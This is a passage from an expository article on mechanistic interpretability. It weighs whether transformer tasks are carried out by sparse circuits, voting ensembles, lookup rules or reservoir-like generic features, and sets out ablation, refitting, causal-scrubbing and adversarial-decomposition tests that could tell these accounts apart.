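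Autoencoders can also score well without learning good features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used trained language models but fixed part of each autoencoder at random values. For example, one version kept random feature directions and learned only when each feature should be active. The best of these partly random versions nearly matched fully trained autoencoders for ease of description (0.87 versus 0.90) and for detecting concepts with a few features (0.69 versus 0.72), and matched them at editing the model's facts (0.73 versus 0.72).

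Their artificial data show how this can happen. They contained 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, some much more common than others. Three of the four types of autoencoder explained about 71% of the variation but recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, mostly the common ones. The researchers suspect that autoencoders often train lazily, making small adjustments to random directions. If so, that would not show that the language model itself trained lazily.

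Without a random control, an interpretability score is therefore weak evidence of what a model learned. If 90% of features pass a test, 85% might also pass in a copy of the model with random weights, or with a partly random autoencoder. Researchers need both controls because each detects a different problem. Circuits made of autoencoder features also need random controls. Removing those features may hurt performance on the task, but removing features with random directions might hurt it too.

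None of this shows that trained models are reservoirs. Features that people can describe in a random transformer may be useless for prediction, and the random Pythia models predicted text very badly.

### Following the residual stream from layer to layer

Some researchers study transformers with methods from neuroscience that treat a network's activity as a path through space. In *Transformer Dynamics* (2025), Fernando and Guitchounts recorded Llama 3.1 8B's residual stream at 64 points, two in each layer, as the model processed short passages from Wikipedia. The residual stream resembles a reservoir's state in that both change step by step.

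The measured correlation of each coordinate between neighbouring points was above 0.8, even in the early layers. This would happen in almost any network with a residual stream. If a coordinate is the sum of ten independent terms of equal size, the total after adding an eleventh has a correlation of about 0.95 with the previous total.

They also plotted each coordinate's value against its rate of change and found that it circled about 11 times on average. When they shuffled the order of the layers, the circling disappeared. But any value that goes up and down will tend to circle on such a plot, because it moves right while its rate of change is positive and left while the rate is negative. Shuffling the layers breaks that link, so the control can't show that the circling does anything useful. An untrained model would be a better control, but they didn't test one.

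One experiment moved the stream to a different position at a single layer and tracked it through the later layers. The stream tended to return towards its normal path after changes in the middle layers, but often didn't after changes at the start or near the end. Disturbances also die out in a reservoir with fading memory. But the same result could come from self-repair, or from later layers adding much larger vectors that swamp the change.

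A reservoir also applies the same random weights to each new input, while the stream passes through layers that each have different, trained weights. Attention can retrieve a word from much earlier in the text without relying on a fading trace. Fernando and Guitchounts argue that the model probably spreads its computation widely, but that could be true of an ensemble or a circuit in superposition as well as a reservoir.

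### The case for generic features in trained models

The best argument for the reservoir-like account starts from the fact that a language model uses the same features for many different purposes. GPT-2 small calculates scores for about 50,000 tokens from a single vector of 768 numbers, so in effect 50,000 readouts share one pool and can't each have their own set of features. Features for grammar, repetition and topic are useful for almost everything the model writes, and would very likely exist even if the training text never required the model to identify an indirect object.

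Drori's nonsense task, in which pruning found a circuit for a rule the model had no reason to learn, also fits this account, because selecting among existing features was enough to perform a new task. Random transformers are further evidence that quite complicated procedures may need little training, at least if the input words are represented in the right form.

The main difficulty is defining the readout. GPT-2 uses the same output table for every sentence, so the table can't select one set of features for the name task and another for arithmetic. An earlier part of the network has to make that selection, and in the name task the evidence suggests that particular attention heads do it. A defender of the reservoir view could count those heads as part of the readout, but then the readout would include much of the circuit that Wang and colleagues described.

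The word "generic" causes a similar problem. A feature for repeated names is generic if it also helps with other tasks, but the name circuit may still need it for a specific step. So showing that many tasks share a feature doesn't tell us whether the model uses it in a circuit.

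## Which experiments can tell the hypotheses apart?

Suppose a researcher studies the name task in a language model with 90 attention heads. Attribution patching gives all the heads similar scores. Removing any one head barely changes accuracy, and average accuracy declines smoothly as the researcher removes more heads at random.

This looks like a vote, but four other explanations also fit:

- In a lookup ensemble, attributions are flat when the researcher averages them over many sentences.
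- A reservoir with small readout weights also declines smoothly.
- A short chain with backup heads has no single necessary head. Its scores could look flat if they contain a shared error, and averaging over random draws would hide its sudden failures.
- In a chain of votes, the model works in steps, and dozens of heads vote on each step.

Seven further tests could narrow these down. The table shows what the basic accounts predict.

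| Test | Sparse circuit | Voting | Lookup | Reservoir |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove heads in ranked instead of random order | Fails after a few removals | Order matters little | Order matters little if the ranking uses average scores | Depends on the readout weights |
| Compare losses input by input | The same few heads matter each time | Nearly all heads matter each time | A different few matter each time | Many heads matter each time |
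| Remove two groups together | Less damage than the separate losses combined, if the groups are successive steps | Separate losses add up | Separate losses add up | Separate losses add up |
| Refit the readout after removing half the heads | No recovery if a step is missing | Little recovery | No recovery where a rule is missing | Nearly full recovery |
| Search an untrained copy for a circuit | Fails | Fails | Fails | May succeed if the copy is wide enough |
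| Change the unit of analysis | Few components in at least one unit | Many, unless the unit combines the votes | Many on average, few on each input | Many |
| Compare training runs | Same steps in different heads | Same spread of small contributions | Rules follow the training text | Features develop even without the task |

### Removing heads in ranked and random order

For the ranked version, the researcher removes the highest-scoring head, scores the rest again to catch backup heads, and repeats.

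Measurement errors can make equal heads look unequal. Suppose 100 heads each contribute 0.04 to a total lead of 4, and each measurement has an error of about 0.04. The ten highest scores will average about 0.11, so those ten heads will seem to provide more than a quarter of the lead when they actually provide a tenth. Ranking heads on one set of sentences and removing them on another corrects for this. The random heads should also match the ranked ones in layer and output size.

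*When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) requires controls of this kind even for removing a single head. It also recommends a continuous measure with room to change, which makes the margin a better choice than accuracy. Finally, it requires checking exactly what the code sets to zero. An attention layer mixes its heads' outputs before adding them to the residual stream, so zeroing part of the mixed vector removes a little of every head instead of removing one head.

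A second task provides another control. In *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) looked for groups of channels that work together in image classifiers. A channel is a set of neurons that detect the same pattern at different places in an image. They calculated each channel's contribution to the top class's score and trained a sparse autoencoder on these contributions. Most earlier work had used the channels' activity instead.

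In the classifier ResNet-50, removing the 2% of channels most relevant to the class "black widow" greatly reduced accuracy on that class and left accuracy on the others largely unchanged. With only the selected channels, the network could accurately classify only black widows. This is evidence against an equal vote among all channels, but it doesn't distinguish a circuit from a lookup rule for spiders, which would be just as specific. Removal worked less well in a vision transformer. For language models, Melander and colleagues have analysed only how the method scales.

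### Looking at each input separately

To tell voting from lookup, the researcher measures how much removing each head changes the margin on each sentence, in absolute value.

If different heads matter on different sentences, the cause could be the names, the wording or noise. The researcher can change only the names, then only the wording. Repeating each measurement with different replacement values shows how much of the variation is noise.

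A fixed procedure can also use different features for different names, so the researcher should include pairs of names that never occurred together in training. A lookup ensemble would have no entry for such a pair, but a fixed procedure should still work.

### Interactions between pairs and groups

The interaction between two components (their joint loss minus the sum of their separate losses) should be negative for two links of a chain and zero for two voters.

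Removing heads in pairs is a poor test when many heads share each step. If 30 heads vote on each of three steps, removing one reduces the lead by 1/30. The interaction between two heads from different steps is only 1/900 of the lead, which is too small to measure reliably. Removing half of the heads in one step reduces the lead by half, and doing this in two steps reduces it by three quarters, so the interaction is a quarter of the lead. The researcher doesn't know the steps in advance but can start by grouping heads by layer.

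The measurement scale can change the answer. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) removed two small pieces of a language model's weights that help it close an angle bracket. The intact model assigned the right token a probability of 54.7%. This fell to 15.8% without one piece, 24.3% without the other and 4.6% with both removed.

In percentage points, the separate losses add up to 69.3 but the joint loss is only 50.1, so the pieces look like links in a chain. In log-odds, the logarithm of $p/(1-p)$, the separate losses are 1.86 and 1.32 and the joint loss is 3.22, very close to their sum of 3.18, so the pieces look like two votes. Log-odds are the better choice here because probabilities can't fall below zero, which limits the joint loss in percentage points. But this is a single prompt, and Bushnaq and colleagues also found signs that one piece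 partly feeds the other.

A component can also seem unimportant because its own effects cancel. Liu, Ganguli and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution*, split a network's output into contributions from complete paths, which pass through one neuron in each layer. The contribution of a path is

$$C_{\text{path}}=\int_0^1\frac{\partial A_L}{\partial A_{L-1}}\cdots\frac{\partial A_1}{\partial A_0}\,\frac{\partial A_0}{\partial\alpha}\,d\alpha$$

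where $A_l$ is the activity of the path's neuron in layer $l$, and $\alpha$ moves the input from a baseline, such as a black image, to the real one. The contributions of all the paths add up to the resulting change in the output.

In a small network that recognizes handwritten digits, one first-layer neuron was active on images of a 3 but added almost nothing to the score for "3". The 16,384 paths from that neuron to the score made large positive and negative contributions that nearly cancelled. A single attribution score for the whole neuron would miss these contributions, so a network can look sparser than it is.

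The researchers also consider paths a sparser description than neurons, because the percentage of paths they needed to reconstruct the neuron's effects was about 100 times smaller than the percentage of neurons. But the paths outnumber the neurons in each layer by 128 to 1, so they probably needed about as many paths as neurons.

In an image transformer, the positive and negative totals for paths through pairs of heads were also similar in size. Some patterns of cancellation changed sign from image to image. The experiments covered image classifiers and a model of the mouse retina, but no language models.

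### Freezing and refitting the readout

The researcher removes a random half of the heads and measures accuracy with the original output table. They then train a new readout for the damaged model and test it on new sentences. In GPT-2 small, they could build this readout by training a 768 × 768 matrix inserted just before the output table. Since the table still has a vector for every name, they can test names that didn't occur in the sentences used to train the matrix.

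A strong recovery would suggest that the removed features were replaceable, as in a reservoir. But the matrix has about 590,000 parameters and may learn part of the task itself. A researcher can check this by fitting a matrix of the same size to the intact model and to a copy with random weights. If the random copy does as well as the damaged model, we can't conclude anything specific about the trained features from the recovery.

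A weak recovery is harder to interpret because the new matrix receives only the sum of the heads' outputs, so it can't change the balance between two heads that write in the same direction. The researcher should also give each remaining head its own adjustable weight. If accuracy still doesn't recover, a reservoir with many interchangeable features becomes unlikely.

### Searching an untrained network

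A circuit search should also run on a copy of the model with random weights, using the same sentences and penalties. If the search finds an equally good circuit there, its result in the trained model provides little evidence about what training produced.

Choosing 1,000 of GPT-2 small's roughly 32,500 connections takes about 6,400 bits of information, in principle enough to fit thousands of arbitrary yes-or-no answers. The researcher should also run the search with the correct answers shuffled, and test every circuit on many new sentences. If the search succeeds with shuffled answers, its success on the random model isn't good evidence for a reservoir.

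Failure would also be ambiguous, because standard random weights may be too small. Shuffling the trained weights within each matrix would be a fairer comparison, because it would keep their sizes but destroy what the model learned.

### Changing the units and the replacement values

The researcher should repeat the main tests on layers, heads, neurons and learned features. If a task needs few components when counted in one kind of unit and many when counted in another, both counts may be right, as with the seven frequencies and roughly 100 neurons in the clock-arithmetic network.

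A suitable choice of unit can make any vote look like a single component. If 100 heads write along the direction from "John" to "Mary", a researcher who treats that direction as one unit will find that one component accounts for the whole effect. Researchers can reduce this risk by choosing the units without using the right answers, and can use a set of random directions of the same size as a baseline.

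Zero, mean and resample ablation should also give broadly the same result. If they don't, Li and Janson's best constant replacement helps estimate how much of the difference is damage from the replacement itself.

### Comparing training runs

Training several copies of a model from different random starts can show which findings are accidents of a single training run. The researcher has to match heads by what they do, because head 5 in one copy has no particular relation to head 5 in another. The researcher should also repeat the search several times on one copy to measure how much the search's results vary by chance.

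Agreement between the copies may come from their shared training text, so changing the text is a better test of the reservoir account. The researcher could train one copy without any sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". If a head for repeated names still develops and does the same job, it is generic in that it didn't need those sentences to develop. If leaving out certain pairs of names makes the model fail only on those pairs, that is evidence for lookup.

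### Causal scrubbing

The tests so far mostly concern how many components matter and how they combine. Causal scrubbing, introduced in Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022), tests an explanation of what information each component carries. If the explanation is right, some of a component's values should be interchangeable.

For example, Wang and colleagues say that the duplicate-token heads mostly record where "John" first occurred, not the name itself. A researcher can therefore replace such a head's output with its output from a sentence about Gary, as long as "Gary" occurs in the same positions as "John". Components that the explanation leaves out receive values from any other sentence. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) points out that the test changes every connection, inside and outside the circuit.

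The score compares the model's loss before and after the swaps. Suppose the loss is 1.0 in the normal model, 3.0 when every value comes from a random sentence, and 1.4 with the swaps the explanation allows. The explanation then recovers 80% of the performance.

Swaps can also show whether the errors of different heads depend on one another. Suppose that on some sentences one head is 3 points too high and another is 3 points too low, and on the rest it's the reverse. Their errors cancel if both replacement values come from the same sentence, but often won't if they come from different sentences. If the heads' errors were independent, the output would hold up under both kinds of swap.

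Causal scrubbing becomes impractical for complicated explanations because the number of paths to test grows exponentially, according to *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023). *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) adds that the method can misidentify correlated features. For example, if the right answer is always the first name in the test sentences, the swaps can't distinguish a head that records the first name from one that records the unrepeated name. Varying the word order removes this correlation.

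A detailed account of a large vote could also pass the test, so passing doesn't show that a circuit is small. Scrubbing is most useful after other experiments have produced a specific explanation to test.

### Ablations chosen to do the most damage

Most circuit tests remove everything outside the circuit at once. Suppose one head outside the circuit adds 3 points to Mary's lead and another subtracts 3. Removing both leaves the lead unchanged, but removing only one changes it by 3 points, so both heads matter. Adversarial ablation searches the components outside the circuit for the combination whose removal does the most damage.

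Bushnaq and colleagues, who include researchers at the company Goodfire, used this idea to split up a model's weights. Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition, approximates each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces called subcomponents:

$$W\approx\sum_c u_c v_c^{T}$$

Each subcomponent reads from one direction, $v_c$, and writes to another, $u_c$, like the units of Yan and colleagues, but these directions needn't be sparse. A matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, so features in superposition can each have their own subcomponent.

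For every word position, a separate network predicts each subcomponent's importance $g_c$, from 0 to 1. Training pushes these values down. It also requires the model's predictions to stay nearly the same when each subcomponent is multiplied by a number between $g_c$ and 1. The method tries random multipliers and also uses gradients to search for those that change the predictions most.

Without such a strict requirement, a decomposition could contain a separate component for each input that gives the right output only for that input. Any network would then look like a lookup table. Testing many combinations of the other components exposes such a decomposition, because switching on components made for different inputs would disrupt the output.

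The model was a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters, trained on general text. The method split the model's 24 attention and MLP matrices into 38,912 subcomponents, of which about 10,000 were in use. On average, 205 of those in use (2.1%) had some importance at each word position.

That is a small share, but the decomposition isn't a complete account of the model. Running only the subcomponents with some importance raised the loss from 2.71 to 2.94, about the level the model had reached after 12% of its training. The decomposition also held up fairly well against a 20-step damage search, but not against a 160-step one. And the method assumes that a network uses only some of its mechanisms on each input, and it rewards low importance, so its sparse result is weak evidence against voting.

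The choice of test can greatly change the result. In one example, the model gave "her" a probability of 58.6% after "The princess lost". Ordinary pruning found six subcomponents that raised this to 89.5%. They formed two pathways, one carrying the fact that the princess is female and the other detecting the verb. But a search for harmful combinations of the other subcomponents found some that lowered the probability to below 0.05%.

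Including that search in the pruning gave a circuit of 150 subcomponents, but the probability could still fall to 44.3%. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that the six subcomponents are enough to promote "her" but not to suppress pathways that favour other words. They think much earlier work on finding circuits has the same problem.

The circuit for "The prince lost" had 160 subcomponents, including 95 of the 150 from the princess example in the same positions. A separate lookup entry for each sentence wouldn't explain this reuse. The count of 150 also doesn't support the idea that the circuit is very small. However, an adversarial test can overcount, because it counts two components as important when they always cancel each other out, even if the pair does nothing useful. Bushnaq and colleagues agree that complete resistance to damage wouldn't necessarily be desirable.

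### Which tests have researchers run on language models?

Researchers have already run several of the tests on language models. Oskin compared ranked and random removal, Gong and colleagues measured how heads compensate for one another, and *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* compared the components that matter on single examples. Li and Janson compared replacement values. Redwood Research applied causal scrubbing to a small language model and to a network that checks whether brackets balance.

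The evidence on refitting is less direct. Gao and colleagues fitted a scale and shift to the scores of their pruned models, which is a very limited form of refitting. *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers* trained readouts on random layers, but didn't remove parts of a trained model and refit the readout. Heap and colleagues used untrained language models as a control for learned features, which is different from searching those models for a circuit.

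Researchers have compared training runs mainly in small networks, such as those trained to do clock arithmetic or sorting. Drori compared a few small story-writing models. Repeating the full set of tests on several large models would be expensive because each model needs its own training run.

### Working through the invented result

In the invented model with 90 heads, suppose Mary leads John by 4 points and the researcher gets these results:

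| Test | Result | Explanations that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Ranked removal on new sentences | The ten top-ranked heads do little more damage than ten random ones | Vote, lookup, reservoir, chain of votes |
| Loss on each sentence | Nearly all heads contribute each time, whatever the names | Vote, reservoir, chain of votes |
| Refitting after removing half the heads | Accuracy rises only from 70% to 71% | Vote, chain of votes |
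| Removing half the heads in the early layers, the middle layers or both | The lead falls to 2, 2 and 1 | Chain of votes |

The last result rules out a plain vote because the separate losses add up to 4 points, while the joint loss is 3. The single removals had already given some evidence against a plain vote. Each causes a loss of about 0.13 points, and the 90 losses add up to 12, whereas in a plain vote they would add up to the lead, which is 4.

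Three steps with 30 voting heads each would explain both results. If $s_1$, $s_2$ and $s_3$ are the shares of heads still working in each step, then

$$\text{lead}=4\,s_1s_2s_3$$

Removing one head lowers one of these shares, and therefore the lead, by a thirtieth. Removing half of all the heads at random leaves a lead of about $4\times\tfrac12\times\tfrac12\times\tfrac12=0.5$, compared with 2 in a plain vote. The lead declines smoothly in both cases, but the shape of the curve differs. The researcher should confirm this difference with other replacement values, since damage from the replacements could also make the losses from removing single heads add up to more than the whole lead.

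The model is both a sparse circuit and a voting ensemble, because three steps are necessary but no individual head is. To check that each step computes a single result, the researcher could replace the 30 heads' separate signals with their average. If performance stays the same, the differences between those heads don't matter for the task, and a diagram with three parts would be a fair summary.

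These tests don't show whether the features are generic. The early heads might detect repeated names in all kinds of text, and only the last 30 might be specific to this task. Training a copy of the model on data without sentences of this form would test that.

Other mixtures would produce different results. If refitting restored half of the lost accuracy, probably only some of the removed features were replaceable. If the same early heads mattered on every sentence but the important later neurons changed with the names, a fixed procedure might be selecting from a set of narrow rules. In such cases, describing each stage separately is more accurate than giving the whole model one label.
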